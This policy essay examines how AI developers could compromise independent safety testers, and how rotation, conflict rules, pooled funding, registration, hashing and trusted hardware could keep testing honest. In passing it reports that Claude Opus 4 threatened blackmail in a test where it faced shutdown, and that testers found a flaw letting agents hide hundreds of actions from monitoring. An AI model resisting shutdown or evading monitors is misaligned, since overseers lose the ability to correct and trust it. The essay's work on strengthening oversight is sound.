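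If the regulator draws each year's tester at random from a pool of four, instead of letting the developer choose, the developer can no longer promise renewal, and it meets any one tester only a quarter as often. The largest one-off favour it can credibly promise then falls from $31 million to about $10 million, and a favour of that size is worth $2 million to the tester. This works only if the testers can't see how the developer treats the others. If they can, the developer would lose the trust of all four by breaking a promise to one, and the limit would return to $31 million.

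South Korea has tried something similar. Under a system introduced in 2019, companies choose their own auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim associate the system with better financial reporting. But research by the Korean Accounting Association for the financial regulator found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, and companies complained of higher costs. *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee discount* reports that fees fell when companies could choose again. This suggests that auditors still compete to please clients once the appointed period ends, so an appointed auditor may already be thinking about the next contract.

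Guaranteed access preserves the most expertise, because the same tester can stay for years. The regulator would have to decide when to remove a tester that works badly, and the developer could still hinder the tester by answering questions slowly. Long service also gives the tester's and developer's staff time to become friends. For AI testing, where few people have the skills, a single term of about six years with guaranteed access is probably better than frequent rotation. The regulator should choose the tester, and the tester should know from the start that the term will not be renewed. The developer might still offer a job or other work afterwards, so restrictions on those favours would have to outlast the term.

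### Telling tacit collusion from trust

De Chiara and Schwarz note that collusion through jobs can work without any explicit agreement, because both sides can see how the firm treated people in the past. Whistleblower protection and close monitoring of meetings do little against it, since nobody has an incriminating message to hand over. In AI testing, the records might show a run of clean reports, each followed by a contract renewal. The tester might have stopped asking for tools that the developer once refused, or accepted the developer's explanation of an odd result without rerunning the test.

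Ordinary trust can leave the same records as collusion. A tester that has found a developer's explanations accurate for three years has good reason to spend its time elsewhere, and a developer has good reason to rehire a tester that knows its systems. The clean reports are also weak evidence of collusion, because an honest tester with a 5% chance of finding proof of danger in each inspection has a 36% chance of finding none in 20.

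A regulator might check whether the developer renews the tester's contract after a damaging report, since renewal would suggest that the tester's fear of losing it was unfounded. This check requires a damaging report, and when collusion works, the tester never files one, so the developer has nothing to punish. A relationship without disputes could therefore be either honest or corrupt.

The Italian data on third terms suggest that it would be more informative to compare reports from years when renewal was possible with reports from years when it was not. But that comparison drew on 1,184 yearly accounts, and an AI tester may inspect only a few models before its term ends. If its last report is the harshest, the reason may be that the last model was the most dangerous.

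## Choosing which benefits to disclose, limit or ban

A regulator can't ban every benefit developers give testers, because testing itself requires some of them. For each benefit, the regulator has to ask whether it could see the benefit change hands and whether it could ban it without losing competent testers. A ban is practical if both answers are yes. If the regulator can see a benefit but testing depends on it, the regulator can require the developer to grant a fixed amount before the inspection starts. If the regulator can't see the benefit, it has to rely on people to disclose it, fine those who don't, and pay a larger reward for evidence to offset any benefits that remain hidden.

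The table applies these two questions to the benefits described earlier. The recommended treatments are judgements.

| Benefit | Can the regulator see it? | Could testers do without it? | Treatment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the test | Yes, in the contract | Only if somebody else pays | Limit: fix it in advance | The fee can't grow with the work |
| Other contracts | Mostly, in the accounts | Non-profits could; consultancies would lose clients | Ban during the work and for a period afterwards | Fewer firms offer to test |
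| Compute credits | Yes, in billing records | No | Limit: allow them only for testing that developer's models | Testers must fund their other research elsewhere |
| Access to models and staff | Partly; a developer can answer slowly | No | Limit: set the level in advance and log refusals | A careless tester is harder to restrict |
| Shares and takeovers | Shares yes, talks rarely | Yes | Ban shares; require both sides to report talks | Start-ups lose a source of money |
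| Jobs | The move yes, the promise no | Partly; recruits value the option | Ban for a year or more after an inspection | Recruitment becomes harder |
| Joint research and praise | Yes | Mostly, but research would suffer | Disclose | Readers have to judge its effect |
| Shared funders | Sometimes | Not easily, as donors are few | Disclose | Donors lose some privacy |
| Close friendships | Rarely | No | Disclose, and reassign staff | A small field has few replacements |

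### Restricting the largest channel first

The favour that gives the tester the most value per dollar is sometimes not the most urgent one to restrict. Suppose the developer in the hospital-network case can again offer follow-on contracts, worth 40 cents to the tester per dollar spent. It can also offer deeper access and spare computing credits, which cost it $1.2 million and are worth $2 million to the tester, and other favours worth 20 cents per dollar. With a stake of $100 million, the tester could then gain up to $41.5 million by staying silent. Stopping the developer from bargaining with access and credits would reduce that figure only to $40 million, while banning the contracts instead would reduce it to $21.8 million. Banning the contracts has the larger effect because the developer can spend far more on them than on access and credits, even though each dollar buys the tester less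 value.

A ban can also push the developer towards favours that are harder to detect. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering hidden evidence if the developer bought the tester's silence with a contract, but only a 2% chance if it used consulting work for a director's relative. The tester values that work at 25 cents for each dollar the developer spends. Without fines, the tester could gain up to $36 million from contracts or $24.5 million from the consulting work. If the reward for evidence is $20 million, the two sides collude with or without the ban, but the ban cuts the chance of discovery from 10% to 2%. If the reward is $25 million, the ban stops the collusion. The regulator should therefore set the reward above what the tester could gain from the favours that remain available under a ban.

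### How auditing treats other business

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 prohibits an audit firm from selling certain services to a company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management functions, investment banking and legal services. The firm may still sell the company tax advice and most other services, but the company's audit committee generally has to approve them in advance, and the company has to disclose the approval to investors.

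The ban removes a reward for leniency and keeps auditors from inspecting their own work. The second purpose matters for AI testers that help fix the models they examine. Goodfire will use its tools inside OpenAI to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", according to its announcement, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under a rule like section 201, a company could do that work or assess the result independently, but not both.

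Researchers disagree about how much audits suffered when auditors also sold other services to the companies they audited. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between fees for such services and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. The second result could be explained by auditors' fear of losing other clients, which DeAngelo described as a protection, but that fear would protect AI testers less.

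A regulator could also limit the share of a tester's income that comes from any one developer. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a firm earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed client two years running. An AI tester funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, even if they all paid the same amount. There are too few large developers to make this possible, so such a limit would work only for testers that get most of their money elsewhere.

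### Jobs after the inspection

Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit within the year before the new audit began. An auditor may still take such a job with a client, but the firm then loses that client, which gives it a reason to watch its own staff.

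That penalty could backfire in AI testing. Replacing an auditor is a nuisance for a company, but a developer might be glad to lose a strict tester. Under the same rule, the developer could disqualify the tester from inspecting its next model by hiring the tester's lead researcher as its head of safety. An AI regulator should instead bar the developer from hiring the researcher for a time and let the tester keep its access.

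Evidence from other fields suggests that future jobs affect inspectors' decisions. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The leniency led to lower-quality patents, as measured by later citations, which counts against the explanation that examiners joined firms whose applications were better.

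*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studies credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It uses other agencies' ratings as a benchmark for what an unbiased analyst would have given. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to that benchmark. There was no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings, so general leniency is unlikely to explain the inflation.

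Future employers can also reward strictness. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the prospect of a private job seemed to make the lawyers enforce the law harder, perhaps because a tough record demonstrated their skill to future employers. However, there was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

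The difference may lie in what the new employer wants. A rated company gains directly from a generous rating, whereas a law firm may want to hire the lawyer who is hardest to beat. This is a reason to limit a hiring ban in AI testing to the developer under inspection. Testers could still build careers by showing the rest of the field that they find flaws others miss. But a tester hoping for a job at a rival developer might exaggerate flaws, so the regulator should also ask about job talks with rivals.

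A short wait alone makes a job only slightly less attractive. In the earlier example, a post that the developer didn't need was worth $600,000 to the tester's employee. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a year reduces that to $540,000. The wait helps more by making the promise less believable, since the developer will already have its clean report by the time the job is due. If the employee sees only a 50% chance that the developer will honor the promise after a year, the promise is worth $270,000.

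The ban also costs honest staff money. Suppose a tester has 50 employees, and without the ban ten of them would leave each year for genuine jobs at developers it inspects, each for an annual raise of $600,000. Making them wait a year costs them $6 million in total, and the tester may have to offer higher salaries to recruit people who know they will face that wait. The regulator can reduce these costs by applying the ban only to people who saw the findings or could influence the report.

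### The rules that AI testers have adopted

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent testing. The forum's September letter lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters and sets its own conditions for testers who work inside developers.

| Rule | What it rules out | What it asks testers to disclose | What it does not specifically cover |
|---|---|---|---|
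| September letter | Ownership or governance by a developer, other significant business with one, and rewards that depend on findings | Potential conflicts of interest, which testers must also mitigate | Job offers and free computing |
| AEF-1 | Organisational or financial control by the developer under test | Conflicts of interest, including a competitor's shares in the tester and staff who also work for a developer | Past jobs, job offers and control by a competitor |

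The gaps listed for AEF-1 come from *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. A staff member who left the developer last month or will join it next month can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

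One of Bak-Coleman's examples is an assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market listing. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist, which did not cover job talks, recorded no simultaneous employment. Readers could still learn about the talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to. A general duty to disclose conflicts can therefore reveal some ties that a specific question misses, but it depends on testers deciding that a tie is worth mentioning.

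The rules for medical guideline panels include an option between disclosure and a ban. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to makers of competing products as relevant. Panel members with such ties may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a tester could let an employee with ties to a developer explain how the developer's systems work, but leave the report's conclusions to colleagues without such ties.

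OpenAI's November protocol for embedded assessments includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so it at least addresses a gap in the Forum's letter. How much a cooling-off period protects depends on its length, which staff it covers, and whether anyone other than the developer can enforce it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI had already listed the competence and independence of assessors among its principles in September. OpenAI also expects several assessors to examine different parts of its safety case, depending on their expertise (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

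None of these conditions helps if the developer can choose lenient people. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. A developer may have security reasons for vetting visitors, but it could also use the vetting to keep out a researcher known for harsh reports. That researcher's replacement could still pass every test of independence. The regulator could require written reasons from the developer for each refusal and let the tester appeal.

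Strict legal rules may leave too few testers who can satisfy them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, but makes an exception if a developer searches for them and can't find any. The more ties between developers and testers a regulator bans, the easier this exception is to claim, so a ban needs enough testers who can meet it.

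A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 set a broader test. It would have let the state's attorney general withdraw recognition from a verification organisation if a change compromised its independence from the AI industry. A general test can cover benefits that a list would miss, but it leaves testers unsure which ties they may keep, and cautious testers might turn down harmless joint research.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

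Disclosure helps most when somebody acts on it. If a regulator learns that a tester is negotiating a contract with the developer, it can send a second team or examine the test records. In the earlier example with fines of $200 million and $5 million, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% cut the reward needed from $13.5 million to $7 million. If nobody checked the disclosure, the reward needed would stay at $13.5 million.

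Readers who can't investigate have to guess how far to discount a report, and they may guess badly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, the average value they suggested rose from about $20 to about $24. The volunteers' average estimate also rose, from about $17 to about $18, because the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

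A regulator is better placed than the volunteers, who could not count the coins, because it can rerun a test. Customers and journalists are closer to the volunteers' position. Mother Jones, for instance, disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The disclosure gives readers reason to be cautious about the article's criticisms, but they still have to check the terms of the assessments to find out whether the criticisms are right.

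Disclosing a conflict of interest also can't restore the independence a tester has lost. METR (2026) opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers can learn from the note that OpenAI could have influenced the text, but not whether it did.

Disclosing favours publicly can help a developer collude. A public register of contracts and hires would show testers whom the developer rewards, and in De Chiara and Schwarz's model this visibility is why jobs work better than secret bribes. The regulator could avoid this by collecting the details in confidence and publishing only that a conflict exists, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to act on what it knows. Testers would probably hear about large contracts and senior hires anyway, so they would learn little from publication.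 Confidential reporting makes more sense for takeover talks and job offers that have not yet led to a deal or a hire.

### Who should pay the tester

Even if the fee is fixed, a developer that pays its tester can hire a different one next time. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for funding mechanisms that assure testers they will keep their funding when their findings are unflattering.

A pooled fund would collect money from several developers and pay testers from the total. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for one, called the AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and scarce to support the necessary testing. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

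The best evidence for pooling comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. Because the experiment tested these changes together, it doesn't show how much pooling would achieve alone, and the random assignment and rechecks may account for much of the improvement.

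A pool weakens a developer's threat only to the extent that the developer loses control of the money. Suppose five developers share control equally, and a tester's future work is worth $18 million to the tester, as in the earlier example of yearly renewals. One unhappy developer can then put only about $3.6 million at risk. But if all five prefer lenient testers, a strict tester could lose the whole $18 million and have no other developer to work for. Rivalry helps, because developers would sometimes want each other's flaws exposed, but each may still not want its own model to face the strictest tester next. An industry body should therefore not decide which testers the fund pays.

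A compulsory levy would let a public body make that decision. Sarbanes-Oxley is a partial precedent. Under it, listed companies provide most of the funding for the board that oversees auditors, through fees based on their market value. For AI, ten inspections a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million. If OpenAI and Anthropic split this in proportion to their third-quarter revenue, OpenAI would pay about $7.4 million and Anthropic about $12.6 million, whatever the inspectors reported.

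The government could also pay testers directly or employ them. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The center's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it kept working and combined the flaws into an attack that succeeded about half the time. This example shows that government testers can do skilled and persistent work, though OpenAI itself chose to publish it.

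Lower public salaries can make a future job at a developer more tempting. For an employee who earned only $200,000, the $1 million offer in the earlier example would be a raise of $800,000 a year instead of $600,000. If the government wants to hire the same people, it has to pay closer to private salaries or impose a longer wait before they can join a developer.

Public money also doesn't remove the developer's control over access. The American and British institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so the company could offer them less access next time if it disliked their findings. A government that pays for testing therefore also needs to give its testers a legal right of access.

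## Making test results hard to hide

A tester that hides the hospital-network transcripts relies on nobody else knowing they exist, because the regulator can demand any file it knows about. A reward gives the tester a reason to hand the transcripts over. The regulator can also organise the testing so that files are hard to hide, which raises the chance of detection and lowers the reward it has to pay.

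Nobody can forge hard evidence in Tirole's sense, and outsiders can check it once they have it. But the regulator may not know it exists, so a tester can claim to have found nothing.

| Evidence | Could the tester forge it? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does the regulator know it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts on the tester's own computer | Not easily | Yes, by repeating the requests | No |
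| Transcripts from a test registered in advance | Not easily | Yes, by repeating the requests | Yes |
| Results on a model that only the developer can run | Possibly | Only with the developer's help | Only if somebody tells it |
| The tester's opinion of the safety staff | Yes | No | Only if it asked for one |

### When silence counts as bad news

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why the last column matters so much. Both study a seller who knows how good a product is. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check any claim. Both papers find that buyers should treat silence as the worst possible news.

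Suppose a test measures how often a model writes working attack code, and the rate is equally likely to be 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Each developer knows its result and can publish it or stay silent. If they all stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 20%, so developers with 0% or 10% would publish to look better. The average among those still silent would then be 30%, so a developer with 20% would publish too. That would raise the average to 35%, and a developer with 30% would publish. Only developers with 40% have nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator can assume that a silent developer's rate is 40%.

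This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know whether a developer has a result. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why company managers can withhold bad news. Investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has nothing to disclose.

If only half of the developers have run the test, those with results of 30% or 40% can stay silent, and the regulator can't tell them from developers that never ran it. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is then about 24%, so neither group gains by publishing. If nine in ten developers have run the test, the estimate rises to about 33%. Developers with 30% would then rather publish, and only those with 40% hide their results.

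An empty report is even less informative in the hospital-network case, where one model in ten is dangerous and a careful search finds proof half the time. After an empty report from an honest tester, the model has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the regulator knew that the tester would hide any proof, the chance would be 10%. The regulator can't reasonably delay every release on that basis, so it has to find out which tests the tester ran and what they produced.

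### From registration to replication

The regulator can start by requiring the tester to register its plan, including the model version, the tests and the dates. If the tester doesn't report the result of a registered test, the regulator can ask for it and assume the worst if it never arrives.

Drug trials show how much registration can reveal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) checked which of 74 studies registered with the American drug regulator had appeared in journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 studies that the regulator considered positive. They had not published 22 of the 36 with negative or questionable results, so someone who read only the journals would not have known that those 22 existed.

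AI testers often find dangerous abilities by improvising, so they can't list every request in advance. They can still register how many hours and how much computing they will spend on improvised testing.

The plan should also fix the number of attempts and the result that counts as dangerous. In the earlier example, a model that writes attack code in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of producing none in a batch of 20. A tester that ran three batches and reported only the best one would have a 74% chance of reporting no attack code. If it had to report all 60 attempts together, the chance would be 5%. If the threshold weren't fixed in advance, a tester that saw three successes in 60 attempts could decide that anything below 10% was acceptable.

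The regulator needs a log of every run to stop a tester from discarding a batch. The developer's servers can give each request a serial number and send the regulator a running count, so a missing transcript leaves a gap in the numbering. Without such a log, testers have to notice missing data themselves. The Indian Express reported that when researchers from METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been accidental, but a numbered log could have shown them on the first day.

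At almost no cost, the servers can also calculate a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code that changes completely if even one word of the transcript changes. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long however large the file is, and nobody has a practical way of constructing another file with the same code. If the regulator receives the code when the servers create the transcript, the tester can't later substitute a milder version undetected.

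A hash doesn't force anyone to produce the file, and a tester could say it had lost the transcripts. But the regulator would know they had existed, so it could treat their absence as bad news, as the buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's papers do.

Hashes would be especially useful where testers can't take evidence away. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises". A developer in that position controls the evidence, but it could let testers write down a 64-character hash and take it home without risking its secrets, because the hash reveals practically nothing about a long transcript.

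Test results should go automatically to the developer and the regulator at the same time, so that the developer has little time to buy the tester's silence. Sending them to the regulator first would leave even less time, but the developer's staff may be able to watch the results arrive on their own servers anyway.

The developer also has to keep the tested model and its settings so that a second team can repeat the work. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes in a common format, which costs less than $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running the model again costs far more, and the developer has to protect the stored copy from theft.

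Suppose these measures raise the chance of detecting hidden evidence from 10% to 25%. With the earlier fines of $200 million for the developer and $5 million for the tester, the reward needed for the hospital-network transcripts falls from $13.5 million to $3.75 million. The regulator pays this reward in 5% of inspections, so it saves an average of about $490,000 per inspection. Record-keeping that costs less than this saves money overall, even without counting the honest mistakes it helps catch.

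### Proving a result without revealing the model

A log doesn't prove that the servers ran the model the developer is about to release. The regulator could check by examining the model, but developers guard their models closely. Two technologies offer the regulator a way to check without the developer handing the model over.

One option is trusted hardware, a protected part of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes the hashes of the program and the model it ran. The regulator can compare the model's hash with that of the released version. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running safety tests this way in *Attestable Audits* and built a prototype using Meta's Llama 3.1. This method doesn't require the developer to reveal its model or the tester to reveal its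 questions.

Trusted hardware is fairly cheap to run. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the H100 chip's protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. On a test that used $500,000 of computing, a 7% slowdown would add $35,000.

But the regulator has to trust the chip, and in AI testing the developer usually controls the building that houses it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD trusted hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has. The regulator could reduce this risk by running the test in a data centre that neither the developer nor the tester controls.

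A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a chip to let one party prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with secret parameters achieved a stated score on a public test.

These proofs take much more computing. Sun, Li and Zhang report in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for 60 short attempts would take 15 hours. If each attempt required the model to run 1,000 times, as a long hacking task easily could, the proofs would take nearly two years. The largest models are also many times bigger. The method is therefore better suited to proving a few important results than a whole inspection.

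Neither technology makes a tester disclose an unwelcome result. A tester with verifiable proof of danger can delete it and report that it found nothing, unless the regulator already knows about the test. The regulator therefore needs registration and logging whether or not it uses either technology.

### What no record can settle

The tester still has to decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what the results mean. These judgements remain hard to verify even if the regulator has every transcript.

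People can read the same transcripts from a scheming test and interpret them very differently. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to switch off the chatbot and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. One of the researchers explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that they had closed off milder options until the model chose blackmail. The researchers argued that such tests show what a model can do under particular conditions, and that eliciting shocking behaviour helps to identify real dangers. UK AISI complained in a 2025 report that many scheming tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions.

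Results are harder to judge when testers have a lot of material to review. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have to examine everything an agent did as well as whether it succeeded, because it may have taken a shortcut that makes its success meaningless. On one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, testing some agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each in computing credits.

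Few organisations have enough people to read so many transcripts, so they use AI to help. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in delegated much of their analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. A complete log can therefore contain a danger that nobody notices. A later team can still find that danger in the log, which would be impossible if the tester had kept no record.

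The choice of tests is the easiest of these judgements for a regulator to influence. The regulator could add a few tests of its own after the tester has registered a plan, so that the tester and the developer can't agree on a set that avoids a known flaw. For opinions that no transcript can support, it would have to rely on weaker methods for soft information, such as comparing separate reports from the tester and the developer.

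### What testers may publish

The 2026 agreements contain few of the measures described above and mainly cover what a tester may see and what it may tell the public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, but the detailed terms of the agreements are narrower than either statement.

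| Tester and developer | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the tester may say about the omission |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | The tester can't independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
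| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories | It can publicly question a redaction without revealing the contents |

The last column addresses the problem Dye described. Suppose 30 of 100 reports contain redactions, and three of those 30 conceal a serious finding. A reader who sees only a blacked-out passage would put the chance of a serious finding at 10%. If the testers can say which redactions affect their conclusions, the reader knows which three reports to worry about without learning any trade secrets.

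After the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, whereas the public received a summary. The summary disclosed that the testers had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a monitoring system, but a regulator could have received the full report in confidence. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

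METR used a similar structure for its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, which covered the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR technical access and non-public information, and received its own private report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the pilot. A regulator with the private reports could check whether they contained anything important that METR left out of the public one. If METR filed a hash of each private report on delivery, an investigator could later confirm that nobody had changed the text.

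The agreement between Transluce and OpenAI has an unusually broad exclusion. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one of them, including its raw reasoning. A company's staff can use an internal model widely, and it can cause harm without reaching customers. If Transluce found a serious flaw in such a model, the public would not learn about it from the report, but the board committee that receives the complete findings would. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to that committee after raising them with its contact at OpenAI.

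OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets the company withhold data because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the data would be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch. Mowshowitz quotes a similar rule for redactions. These rules are useful only if somebody can tell why the developer withheld the information. A developer can often give a truthful security reason for withholding a file that would also embarrass it, so the regulator would need a referee who can see the file.

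OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, and the attestation rule described earlier limits what Apollo can publish from those conversations. These restrictions protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but they also give it some control over an important source of leads, since an employee may be the only person who can tell a tester which records to request.

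METR will be able to set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only for one training run and with the access OpenAI agrees to. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Anthropic's agreement with METR goes furthest. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, CNA reported. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models are off limits, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share design details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague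 working on the same risks.

The METR team also has to keep its work secret from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer people would notice if the team left something out. Registering its tests with a regulator would partly make up for that.

A separate METR report on Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows how redactions can limit what readers learn. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended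 them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. The report still gave its main conclusion, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

Testers may also soften a report even when nothing is redacted. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to The Indian Express, they said that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report with some concern that it might deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. They wanted to preserve outside scrutiny, and nothing suggests a bargain with OpenAI. Still, their disclosure shows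 that depending on a developer's goodwill can affect what a careful tester writes. For the same reason, a tester with the right to question redactions may hesitate to use it.

### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers said the November agreements fell short of this. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of testers and OpenAI's decision to allow the assessments voluntarily, but he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

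OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that assessors have a process for getting formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of access. Access to model versions, training data and monitoring records can be deep even if a tester can't read staff messages or talk freely to employees. But for finding hidden evidence, broad access has an advantage over deep access to selected files, because it lets a tester come across records that nobody thought, or wanted, to mention.

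### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company and the researchers disagree about why they were dismissed.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns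 and generally kept employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

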